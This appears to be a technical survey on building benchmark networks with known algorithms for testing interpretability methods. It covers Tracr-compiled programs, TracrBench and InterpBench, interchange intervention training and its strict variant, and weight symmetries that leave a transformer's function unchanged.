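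Other compilers start from different languages. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) introduces PSL, a language designed for transformers that generate text one token at a time. Code released with *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compiles Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can in principle run any algorithm. For C-RASP, a relative of RASP, a known construction gives a network whose width is about twice the number of variables in the program. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that this width is an upper limit, and that encodings that use nearly perpendicular directions might need less.

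A more recent idea is to put a known algorithm inside an existing language model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model, layer by layer, to reproduce the activations of a network compiled with Tracr. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into pretrained weights without any training. It lists several of Tracr's assumptions that modern models violate, including absolute position numbers and the absence of normalisation. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles one language model into another. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes writing weights directly, without a programming language or compiler.

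A pretrained host gives an interpretability method much more to search through than a Tracr network does. But the circuits in *A CPU Inside an LLM* are so sparse, with fewer than 0.06% of weights non-zero, that a method might find them for that reason alone. The host may also have its own way of doing the task, in which case the injected algorithm is only part of the correct explanation.

### Collections of programs

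Writing RASP is slow, which limits how many algorithms a benchmark can cover. Thurnherr and Scheurer asked GPT-4 to write RASP programs for 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 according to whether its position is even or odd. Only 49 were correct, and they wrote the other 72 themselves. In a later test on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo was given 20 example programs and up to five attempts at each task. It solved 57, mostly with short programs, but solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. These models were from 2024, so the results don't show what current models can do.

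Every program in TracrBench had to pass five checks:

1. The program runs without errors.
2. Its outputs match those of a Python function written by hand, on 1,000 inputs of up to ten tokens.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that would not compile correctly.
4. It compiles into weights.
5. The compiled network gives the same outputs as the program on the same 1,000 inputs.

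Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled network has 2.7 million parameters. A correct program doesn't guarantee a usable benchmark case. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trained more realistic networks to follow 30 TracrBench programs, and only 8 passed its checks.

Programs can also be generated automatically. Thurnherr and Scheurer mention two projects that produce large numbers of programs by combining RASP operations at random, but object that these programs are hard to understand and don't resemble realistic algorithms. RaspBugs, a benchmark from *Gradient-Based Program Repair* (2025), starts from six correct programs and introduces errors with 15 kinds of edit, such as changing a constant or negating a selection. It was made for research on fixing bugs, but it could also provide algorithms for testing interpretability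 methods that differ from a known one in a single operation. Most of these variants would also behave differently from the original.

### Programs learned from data

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train a transformer under constraints that let it be translated automatically into Python, instead of writing the program by hand. Each component reads a fixed set of variables from the residual stream and writes its result to its own separate place in the stream. In the basic type of attention head, each position takes a value from exactly one other position. Each MLP is a lookup table.

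Gradient descent can't choose directly between discrete options, such as which variable a head should read. Training therefore starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until one option remains. On five of seven tasks from the original RASP paper, the best program got more than 99% of tokens right. The worst result was 75.69%, on listing the tokens of a sequence by frequency.

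The learned programs are readable line by line, but they are not what a person would write. One sorting program is about 300 lines long. Near the start of the sequence, one of its heads checks for a 1 and makes the answer 1 more likely if there is one. Further along, the same head checks for a 4. Weiss and colleagues solve the task with two layers and one head, while the best learned program has three layers with eight heads each. Such a program can still serve as a reference algorithm, since its variables and their effects are known exactly. But a plausible explanation of the network, such as "count the smaller numbers, then move each number to its place", would be wrong.

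Several newer projects also recover programs from examples or weights. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts short algebraic programs from a specially designed transformer, and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained transformers into a variant of RASP. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search directly for C-RASP programs that fit given examples, without using a network, and check C-RASP programs with automatic verification tools.

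Such checks matter because accuracy on a sample of inputs can hide mistakes. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained Friedman and colleagues' kind of program on nine tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right. On addition, the best of their initial programs got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of whole answers. Turning the trained network into a program can also reduce accuracy. At one point in training, an addition network whose choices were still mixed got 90.50% of whole answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.16%.

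Even a perfect test score on whole answers did not guarantee a correct program. One program, which counts how often each number occurs in its input, made no mistakes on its test sample but answered six at every position when given seven 4s. The extracted code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example had needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained from five random seeds. They tested the five networks on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols and found no errors.

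## Training varied networks to follow the compiled one

Researchers turn one compiled network into a varied family by training new transformers from random weights. The new networks must match both the compiled network's outputs and its responses to interventions.

### Training on interventions

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT). Earlier work had used interchange interventions to examine trained networks. IIT performs the same intervention on the reference algorithm and the network during training, and trains the network to match the algorithm's output.

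Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both 1. The reference algorithm keeps each input in a variable of its own. The network has two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and *h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*.

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The alignment assigns *h*₁ to *p* and *h*₂ to *q*. If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and *p* is given its source value, the algorithm has *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, so it outputs "true". In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.45 while *h*₂ stays at 0.5. The sum is 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

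The network fails because each neuron also depends slightly on the other input, and the sum exceeds 1 only with those small contributions. Six of the 32 possible interventions (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two variables) fail this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. A single weight update, computed from one of the failing interventions, raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

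IIT copies an activation from the network's own run on the source, so training updates the weights that produced that activation as well as the weights used in the run on the base. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is because the loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so each term must be zero, and the two outputs agree for every pair. The guarantee covers one variable at a time, because each intervention replaces one variable and lets the model recompute whatever depends on it.

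Geiger and colleagues wanted networks that generalise better, rather than test subjects for interpretability, but two of their three experiments are still informative about how to make a family. In one, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Extra training examples built with the reference algorithm led to perfect answers but a very low IIA, so they did not make the model compute its answers as the algorithm does. IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the researchers aligned the variable with a suitable layer.

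In the other experiment, a network turned commands into movements on a grid. When the target lay in a direction absent from the training data, the network trained with IIT produced the right movements 0.26% of the time, and its IIA was 5.24%. A network may therefore implement the reference algorithm only on inputs like those in its training data.

### What plain IIT misses

IIT never intervenes on parts of the network that the alignment leaves out. Suppose the reference algorithm computes 3*x* + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three parts. Part A computes 3*x* + 2 and is the only aligned part. Part B computes *x* and part C computes −*x*. With *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 4 as the source, the network behaves as follows:

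| Part that takes its source value | A | B | C | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

The first two rows are correct for any base and source, so accuracy and IIA are both perfect, and IIT has nothing left to correct. Yet B and C each affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same function and another network with one aligned part and two unaligned ones. They point out that unaligned parts can take over some of the computation that the aligned ones should do.

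This makes a benchmark's answer key wrong. The key would list only A, so a method would lose marks for reporting B as part of the circuit, even though replacing B does change the output. In practice, Gupta and colleagues found unaligned parts with large effects in many of the networks they trained with plain IIT.

### The three losses of SIIT

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for such effects. Let H be the compiled network and L the network in training. For a base *b* and a source *s*, write L(*b*; *U* ← *s*) for the output of L on *b* when part *U* takes the value it would have on *s*. The three losses are:

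behaviour loss = Σ Loss(H(*b*), L(*b*))

intervention loss = Σ Loss(H(*b*; *V* ← *s*), L(*b*; Π(*V*) ← *s*))

strictness loss = Σ Loss(H(*b*), L(*b*; *U* ← *s*))

Here *V* is a part of the compiled network that carries out a step of the program, Π(*V*) is the part of L that the alignment assigns to *V*, and *U* is an unaligned part of L. Loss measures how far apart two outputs are. Gupta and colleagues use cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The sums run over the inputs or pairs of inputs in the training data.

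The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes. The intervention loss is the one from IIT. The strictness loss penalises wrong answers when an unaligned part takes a value from another input. In the 3*x* + 2 example, replacing B gives a strictness loss of (8 − 5)² = 9.

For example, the program frac_prevs computes the share of tokens so far that equal "x". In its compiled network, the MLP in layer 1 computes is_x and a head in layer 2 averages it.

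1. Choose an architecture with at least as many layers, and at least as many heads in each layer, as the compiled network. Suppose it has two layers with four heads each.
2. Assign each working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. Here is_x goes to the MLP in layer 1 and the average goes to, say, the third head in layer 2. That leaves eight unaligned parts, namely seven heads and one MLP.
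3. Set the new network's weights at random.
4. Draw a base and a source, such as "x a c x" and "a x x a".
5. Choose an aligned part and intervene on it in both networks. If the choice is is_x, its values change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 0, and the output should become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Adjust the weights to reduce the intervention loss.
6. Choose an unaligned part and replace its value. The output should stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Adjust the weights to reduce the strictness loss.
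7. Run the network on the base without intervening, and adjust the weights to reduce the behaviour loss.
8. Repeat from step 4 until the network passes on inputs held back from training.

Step 5 rules out a shortcut in which the head in layer 2 reads the tokens directly from the residual stream and ignores the MLP. The output would still be correct, but replacing the MLP's value would not change it.

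Strictness still allows an unaligned part to add a nonzero constant, because a constant is the same on every source input. In a network for 3*x* + 2, the aligned part could compute 3*x* while an unaligned part always adds 2, and all three losses would be zero. Gupta and colleagues also note that such a part needs to be constant only on the task's inputs. Swapping in the part's value from another of these inputs does not change the output, but setting it to zero does, so whether the part counts as belonging to the circuit depends on how a method intervenes.

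### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

InterpBench contains 85 networks that follow compiled programs and one that follows a circuit designed by hand. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the 85 networks and the one with the hand-designed circuit in their main evaluation, and added the other 69 later.

The new networks have up to four attention heads in each layer, while Tracr's usually have one or two. The extra heads give each network parts outside the circuit, because finding the circuit would be too easy without them. Gupta and colleagues assigned each working head of the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer.

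They generated between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs for each task and ran the compiled network on them to get the correct outputs. Even 20,000 inputs form 400 million ordered pairs of base and source. The behaviour and intervention losses each had a weight of 1, while the strictness loss had a weight between 0.4 and 10 depending on the task, and frac_prevs needed the highest value. They trained the main networks until IIA and its strict counterpart, SIIA, both reached 100% on a validation set a fifth the size of the training set. SIIA is the share of interventions on unaligned parts that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

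The hand-designed circuit simplifies one that earlier researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2 small. The task is indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One step of the circuit finds a name that occurs twice, another passes this information on, and the last raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. The network trained to follow it has six layers of four heads, and each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer. Gupta and colleagues applied the intervention and strictness losses only to the last word and gave them ten times the weight of the ordinary prediction loss on the other words. This case shows that SIIT works with any reference algorithm on which one can perform interventions, whether or not a compiler produced it.

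The trained networks are clearly more ordinary than the compiled ones in some respects. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix was from that in an ordinary network, trained only on the task. The distance was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one, where zero would mean identical distributions. They also ran ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, at several settings and disabled the parts of each network it rejected. Across five tasks, the resulting changes in accuracy correlated at 0.80 between SIIT and ordinary networks, and at 0.57 between compiled and ordinary ones. The ACDC result is more relevant because networks with similar distributions of weights can still organise their computation differently. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out that the SIIT networks, like Tracr's, are unrealistic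 in having no normalisation layers.

InterpBench has fewer distinct circuits than networks. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reused the benchmark, it set aside 48 networks because their circuits were the same as those of eight others. Many InterpBench programs apply a function to each number separately, such as squaring it or taking its cosine, and a single MLP can do that. These programs compute different things but have the same circuit at the level of whole heads and MLPs. The same study excluded one released network as defective. It also counts 84 compiled cases and two for indirect object identification, while the original paper counts 85 and one. The original paper lists the task of removing consecutive duplicates twice, once among its main cases and once among its later ones, which may explain the missing compiled case.

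Some of the programs are also poor examples of algorithms. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, reviewed the networks available at the time. They found that some tasks did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. They considered five cases the most robust:

- frac_prevs;
- the share of opening brackets so far minus the share of closing ones;
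- labelling each token as rare, common or frequent;
- removing consecutive duplicates;
- extracting the unique tokens from a sequence.

For building a family of networks that implement a single algorithm, one of these is a better starting point than a program that is effectively a lookup table.

### From one reference to many networks

SIIT can produce as many networks for one algorithm as a researcher has time to train. At one to eight hours each, 100 networks for one algorithm would take 100 to 800 hours on one GPU. Most of the choices that InterpBench settled with a rule could vary from one network to the next:

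| Choice | Rule in InterpBench | How it could vary in a family |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | A new seed for each network |
| Number of heads | Up to 4 per layer | Any number from the compiled network's upwards |
| Head for each step | Random head in the same layer | A new random choice for each network |
| Width of each head | Half that of the compiled network | Any width that can hold the information |
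| Width of the residual stream | Number of heads times head width | Any width that can hold the information |
| Width of the MLPs | Four times the residual stream | Wider or narrower |
| Layer for each step | Same as in the compiled network | Fixed, unless the researcher changes the mapping |

The last row gives the main restriction. If each layer of the compiled network corresponds to the same layer of the new one, every member of the family carries out each step at the same depth. An interpretability method could then do well by learning where the steps usually are. A researcher can add layers at the end and treat their parts as unaligned, but the algorithm's steps stay at the same depth.

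Choosing different heads adds little variety, because reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change what a network computes. In the frac_prevs example, the averaging step can go to any of four heads, but these choices differ only in numbering. Varying the head does still protect against a method that always favours a particular one, such as the first. A looser mapping that let steps move between layers would add more variety, because the steps only have to stay in order. In a network with four layers, the MLP that computes is_x can be in any of the first three, and the head that averages is_x can be in any later layer, which allows six placements instead of one.

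Some evidence suggests that SIIT would fail more often with unusual placements. Geiger and colleagues found that alignment strongly affected how well plain IIT worked. In the sentence task, accuracy was lower when the variable was aligned with one of the first few layers of a 12-layer network, and nearly perfect when it was aligned with layer 6 or later. In a task with four handwritten digits in a grid, each digit's variable had to be directly above its part of the image, and aligning layers close to the output did not work.

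SIIT also lets networks vary inside each part. The losses depend only on what happens to the output when a part's activations change, so two networks can represent is_x along different directions in the residual stream. Attention heads can vary further because each head computes both which positions to attend to and what to copy from them. Gupta and colleagues intervened only on whole heads, and they note that a trained head can therefore perform its step through the choice of positions, the copied content or a mixture of the two. Networks that differ in this way implement the same algorithm at the level of heads but not necessarily at a finer level.

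Some training attempts fail. In tests on seven tasks, Gupta and colleagues found that the seed made hardly any difference for some tasks and a large difference for others. On four tasks, the average results after ten passes through the data were best when the strictness weight was half the weight of the other two losses. Lower values reduced SIIA, and higher values reduced IIA.

The failure rate can be high on new programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* had to discard 22 TracrBench programs, one because it did not compile within the time limit and 21 because the network trained with SIIT failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. These programs may be harder than average, since InterpBench already includes 59 others from the same collection. Discarding failed networks is necessary, but it leaves a family with only the kinds of implementation that training finds easily.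 If only one seed or architecture in ten succeeds, the successful networks may resemble one another more than the range of seeds or architectures tried would suggest.

### Several known circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs only one task, while a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained networks that contain several known circuits, with one MLP serving more than one of them. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things and are one reason real networks are hard to interpret.

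Anders and Garriga-Alonso first changed the training procedure. The original version of SIIT updates the weights three times for each batch of data, once for each loss. A single update on the sum of the losses had worked less well, and they confirmed this with the usual settings of the optimiser, Adam. Adam scales its steps by a running average of past squared gradients, and they suspected that this average reached too far back. Lowering a setting called β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 shortens it from roughly the last thousand updates to roughly the last ten. With that change, training on the summed loss converged, so it no longer had to alternate between three objectives.

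In the second change, Anders and Garriga-Alonso include each unaligned part in the SIIT intervention with a probability of 50%, instead of replacing one part at a time. Replacing one at a time could allow backup behaviour. For example, if two spare heads repeat the work of an aligned head and only one spare head has a wrong value at a time, a later MLP could learn to compare the heads and ignore the odd one out. Replacing all the unaligned parts every time would not work either, because errors can cancel, as those of B and C do in the 3*x* + 2 example when both change together. With random selection, half of the draws replace exactly one of B and C, which reveals the problem. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had no direct evidence that backup behaviour occurred under the old procedure, and describe it as speculation.

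They also made three smaller changes:

- The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training instead of staying fixed.
- The behaviour and strictness losses both have a weight of 0.4, and the intervention loss has a weight of 1 because matching the algorithm's response to interventions is the hardest part.
- The final check measures IIA for every aligned part and takes the average, where the earlier code tested only one part for each validation batch.

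Gupta and colleagues adopted the summed loss, the lower β₂, the random selection of parts and the falling learning rate for the 69 networks they added later. InterpBench therefore contains networks from two versions of SIIT. If a method performs differently on the main and later cases, the difference may come from the training procedure, the algorithms or both.

For the combined networks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed reference algorithms by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether a sequence has more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has occurred before. They first trained a separate network to follow each algorithm, to make sure that a transformer could do so.

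The choice of training data matters even for such simple tasks. The algorithm for balanced brackets adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. A sequence is balanced if the running total never falls below zero and ends at zero. For example, "())(" fails only the first condition because its total drops to −1, and "(()" fails only the second because its total ends at 1. Almost all random sequences are unbalanced, so a network that always answers "no" would be right about 99% of the time. Most of them also fail both conditions, so correcting one of the two intermediate results would not change the answer, and the intervention loss would be weak evidence of whether the network computes them separately. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a data set with many balanced sequences and many that fail exactly one condition.

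In the combined network, a number at the start of each input identifies the task, and a separate attention head reads it. Padding makes all inputs equally long. The circuits share MLPs, but each has its own attention heads. The reference for the combined network runs all the individual algorithms and returns the answer of the one that the task number selects.

Intervening on the task number can give an algorithm tokens it has no rule for. For example, if the base is a sequence of letters and the source is a sequence of brackets, replacing the task number makes the bracket algorithm process letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace each unknown token with a random one that the algorithm can process. This keeps the reference defined for every intervention, but the correct answer in these cases depends partly on a random choice unrelated to either task.

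Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained and released networks of this kind but did not have time to check whether any neurons were polysemantic. They may not be, because tasks that share an MLP could use different neurons in it. The two researchers expect superposition to require either many more tasks or a much narrower network. They had also planned to use the networks to test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into interpretable features. If an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, either the autoencoder or SIIT could be at fault, and they left open how to tell which.

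## Changing a network's weights without changing its algorithm

SIIT trains every member of a family from scratch. A researcher can also derive new members from one working implementation. Some changes to the weights provably leave every output the same. A researcher can also overwrite parts that seem irrelevant to the task, or continue training while limiting how far the weights may move, but neither approach is proven to preserve the algorithm.

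### Reordering and rescaling

An MLP computes *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*). Each row of *W*₁ holds one neuron's input weights, σ is the activation function, and each column of *W*₂ holds one neuron's output weights. Take a network with two ReLU neurons:

*y* = 3 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 2 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

On the input (3, 1), the neurons' activations are 4 and 2, so *y* = 12 + 4 = 16.

The order of the neurons is arbitrary. If *P* is a matrix that reorders a list, replacing *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, provided all the neurons use the same activation function. Swapping the two neurons in the example still gives 2·2 + 3·4 = 16. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that the neurons in each MLP of a transformer can be reordered independently. A transformer with three MLPs of four neurons each therefore has 24³ = 13,824 equivalent orderings.

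ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*. One can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by *c* and divide its output weights by *c*. With *c* = 10, the first neuron's activation rises from 4 to 40 and its output weight falls from 3 to 0.3, so it still contributes 12. Rescaling fails for activation functions without this property. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has GELU(2) ≈ 1.95 but 2 GELU(1) ≈ 1.68. For tanh, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists only flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights.

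Attention heads can be changed in more ways. They can be reordered within a layer, and each head allows two changes of basis. A head scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query vector *q* from one and a key vector *k* from the other. For any invertible matrix *M*, replacing *q* with *Mq* and *k* with (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*k* leaves the score the same. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. Doubling the first number in the query and halving it in the key gives 2·1.5 + 2·1 = 5. Models that encode positions by rotating queries and keys allow fewer choices of *M*, because *M* must commute with those rotations. The second change of basis applies to the content that the head copies, and the head's output weights can be adjusted to undo it.

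### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation of the residual stream affects every layer at once. Let *Q* be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that the outputs stay the same after these replacements:

- every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, changes from *W* to *QW*, and output biases change from *b* to *Qb*;
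- every matrix that reads from the stream, including the final one that scores the possible answers, changes from *W* to *WQ*ᵀ.

Each component receives the same input as before, because *Q*ᵀ undoes *Q* before any nonlinear step. Ashkboos and colleagues used this to shrink language models by rotating the stream so that some dimensions carried little information, then deleting those dimensions.

The proof depends on the normalisation layers. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which stays the same under rotation. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, which a rotation can change. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and the next component reads it with the weights (1, 2). A quarter turn changes these to (−4, 3) and (−2, 1). Their dot product is still 11, but the mean of the stream's coordinates changes from 3.5 to −0.5.

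| Normalisation | Original stream after normalising | Value read | Rotated stream after normalising | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 11 | (−4, 3) | 11 |
| RMSNorm | (0.85, 1.13) | 3.11 | (−1.13, 0.85) | 3.11 |
| LayerNorm | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 3 |

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failure to LayerNorm removing the component along one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream. Every vector in the stream then has a mean of zero, so the remaining step is RMSNorm. They also move each normalisation layer's learned scales into the weights that read from that layer.

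Networks compiled with Tracr or trained for InterpBench have no normalisation layers, so any invertible matrix works, not just an orthogonal one, as long as the reading weights use its inverse. The matrix can therefore stretch and skew the residual stream as well as rotate it.

Researchers can combine all these changes. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves, block by block, that rotating the residual stream and the contents of the attention heads and reordering the MLP neurons doesn't change the function a transformer with RMSNorm computes.

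### Adding parts that do nothing

The changes so far keep the architecture fixed, but one can also vary it by adding parts that don't affect the network's output. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, give six ways to do this for transformers with RMSNorm. They wanted to save computation by growing a trained model instead of starting again, so they leave as many of the new weights unconstrained as possible.

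| What grows | What must start at zero | What else must change |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in an MLP | Output weights of the new neurons | Nothing |
| Heads in a layer | Output weights of the new heads | Nothing |
| Size of a head's output | Output weights for the new dimensions | Nothing |
| Size of queries and keys | Key weights for the new dimensions | Multiply the old key weights by √(new size / old size) |
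| Width of the residual stream | Weights that write to the new dimensions, and their normalisation scales | Multiply the old normalisation scales by √(old width / new width) |
| Number of layers | Output weights of the new attention heads and MLP, and the MLP's output bias | Nothing |

The two rescalings compensate for averages that depend on size. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Adding two empty dimensions lowers the root mean square from 3.54 to 2.5, so the first two coordinates become 1.2 and 1.6 instead. Multiplying them by √(2/4) restores 0.85 and 1.13.

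Adding layers is especially useful for generating a family because the new layers can go anywhere. A researcher can use them to push later steps of the algorithm deeper into the network than InterpBench's layer-by-layer mapping allows, and to vary the number of layers between steps.

A method could identify the idle parts by their zero output weights and ignore them. An idle neuron's input weights can take any value, though, so the neuron can compute something that looks relevant. In a network that adds three numbers as *a* + (*b* + *c*), an idle neuron could compute *a* + *b*, which would mislead a probe.

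Parts that cancel each other avoid the zeros. Like parts B and C in the 3*x* + 2 example, they have no joint effect, but replacing only one changes the output. For example, the two-neuron network could gain two neurons that both compute ReLU(*x*₁), with output weights of 5 and −5. On the input (3, 1), they contribute 15 − 15 = 0. A method that reports these neurons is right at the level of single neurons, though the pair makes no difference at the level of whole MLPs. Two cancelling attention heads would change the circuit even at the level of heads.

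A neuron can also be split into two copies, with its output weight divided between them, for example 3 into 1 and 2. Both copies then affect the output, so the alignment has to assign both to the same variable.

No complete list of exact changes exists for ReLU networks. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under known conditions, the only exact changes are reordering and sign changes. ReLU networks can have exact changes besides reordering and rescaling. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*ax* + *b*) with *a* = 0 always outputs zero whether *b* is 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other. More changes are possible if the outputs only have to match on the task's inputs. For example, a neuron that never activates on those inputs can have any output weight.

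### What a method should still report

Reordering, rescaling and rotation each re-encode the activations in a way that the neighbouring weights undo. The outputs therefore stay the same, and every intervention on the original network has a counterpart in the changed one with the same result. Sun and Toneva state the general rule that one can change the basis of a variable in a circuit along with the functions that use it, or add a variable that doesn't contribute to the output.

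The exact changes can test a method because the right response to each is known in advance:

| Change | What should stay the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or heads | The circuit, apart from the numbering | The index of a neuron or head |
| Rescaling a neuron | The inputs that activate it, and the effect of an interchange intervention | The size of its activations and weights |
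| Rotating the residual stream | The circuit of heads and MLPs, and the variable that each subspace holds | The coordinates that each variable uses |
| Adding idle parts | The circuit and the effects of interventions on it | The share of the network that the circuit takes up |

Tracr's network for frac_prevs shows the effect of a rotation. At the last position of "x a c x", the coordinates for is_x and frac_prevs hold 1 and 0.5. A rotation by 45 degrees changes them to 0.35 and 1.06. Neither coordinate now holds either variable, so a description that lists one variable per coordinate is false. A description in terms of subspaces still works, because adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2 gives back is_x = 1. The subspace has moved, so an interpretability method should return different numbers for it, and rotating those numbers back should recover the original answer.

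Individual neurons matter more inside an MLP than coordinates do in the residual stream, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons' activations would generally change the output, and only their order and, for ReLU, their scale are arbitrary. A neuron-by-neuron description of an MLP can therefore still hold after any of the exact changes except splitting, while a coordinate-by-coordinate description of the residual stream can't hold after a rotation. Neither description necessarily holds across separately trained networks, which may spread one variable over different numbers of neurons.

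Success on a family made only with exact changes is weak evidence that a method generalises. If a method ignores the basis, testing it on 100 rotated copies gives no more information than testing it on one. The copies can also be recognisable as copies. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) notes that a rotated language model can easily go undetected because its outputs are unchanged, but presents a statistic for comparing models that is robust to such rotations. These changes are probably best used on networks that already differ in other ways, so that a method can't succeed by relying on a convenient basis.

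### Overwriting the heads that do not matter

Pretrained language models have no reference algorithm to train towards. Sun and Toneva make families from these models by changing the components that a task doesn't seem to need. They reason that altering a component outside the task's circuit gives a new implementation of whatever algorithm the circuit carries out.

Their main example is indirect object identification, the name-completion task that InterpBench also includes. For GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the procedure is:

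1. Measure how much each head contributes to the task by intervening on it, and list the heads that drive the answer. The list includes heads 1 and 10 in layer 0, head 2 in layer 2 and head 11 in layer 4, with both layers and heads numbered from zero.
2. Take a sentence that starts "When John went to the store with Mary" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary".
3. Swap the names throughout, which makes the right answer "John". Run the model on this version and record the outputs of the heads that are not on the list.
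4. Run the model on the original sentence, but give unlisted heads the outputs recorded in step 3.
5. Count the result as a new implementation.

Sun and Toneva made 10 implementations in this way for each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 2.9 billion parameters. They used the families to test whether two models share an algorithm, and mostly found agreement within each model series but not between GPT-2 and Pythia.

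This procedure doesn't change any weights. The altered heads follow a new rule, "swap the names and then compute the usual output", so the result is a different causal model built on the same weights. It qualifies as another implementation under Sun and Toneva's definition, in which an implementation is a set of functions that the reference algorithm abstracts.

Sun and Toneva's method doesn't require a full analysis of the circuit, only a set of individually unimportant components, which existing scoring methods can identify quickly. But these components may still matter together. Suppose two heads both supply the repeated name, and a later layer needs only one of them. Replacing either head alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but replacing both removes the name. The altered model then either computes the answer in a different way or gets it wrong. Checking that each altered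 model still answers correctly would catch the wrong answers, but not necessarily the change in how the model computes them.

The choice of counterfactual also limits which errors the procedure can reveal. Swapping the names changes which name is repeated but not where the names occur, so a head that only tracks the position of the repeated name would give nearly the same output on both sentences. If the list wrongly omitted such a head, the procedure would replace its output with an almost identical one, and the model would still answer "Mary". Harmless heads that ignore the names also change little, so the new implementation may differ from the original less than the number of altered heads suggests.

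The listed heads carry out the algorithm, and they have the same weights and sit in the same layers in all 10 implementations from one model. The family therefore varies everything except how the networks carry out the algorithm. An interpretability method that picks up some quirk of GPT-2's important heads would find that quirk in every member of the GPT-2 family. By contrast, the networks that Sun and Toneva trained with SIIT to detect permutations have two to six layers, two to eight heads, and widths from 32 to 2,048.

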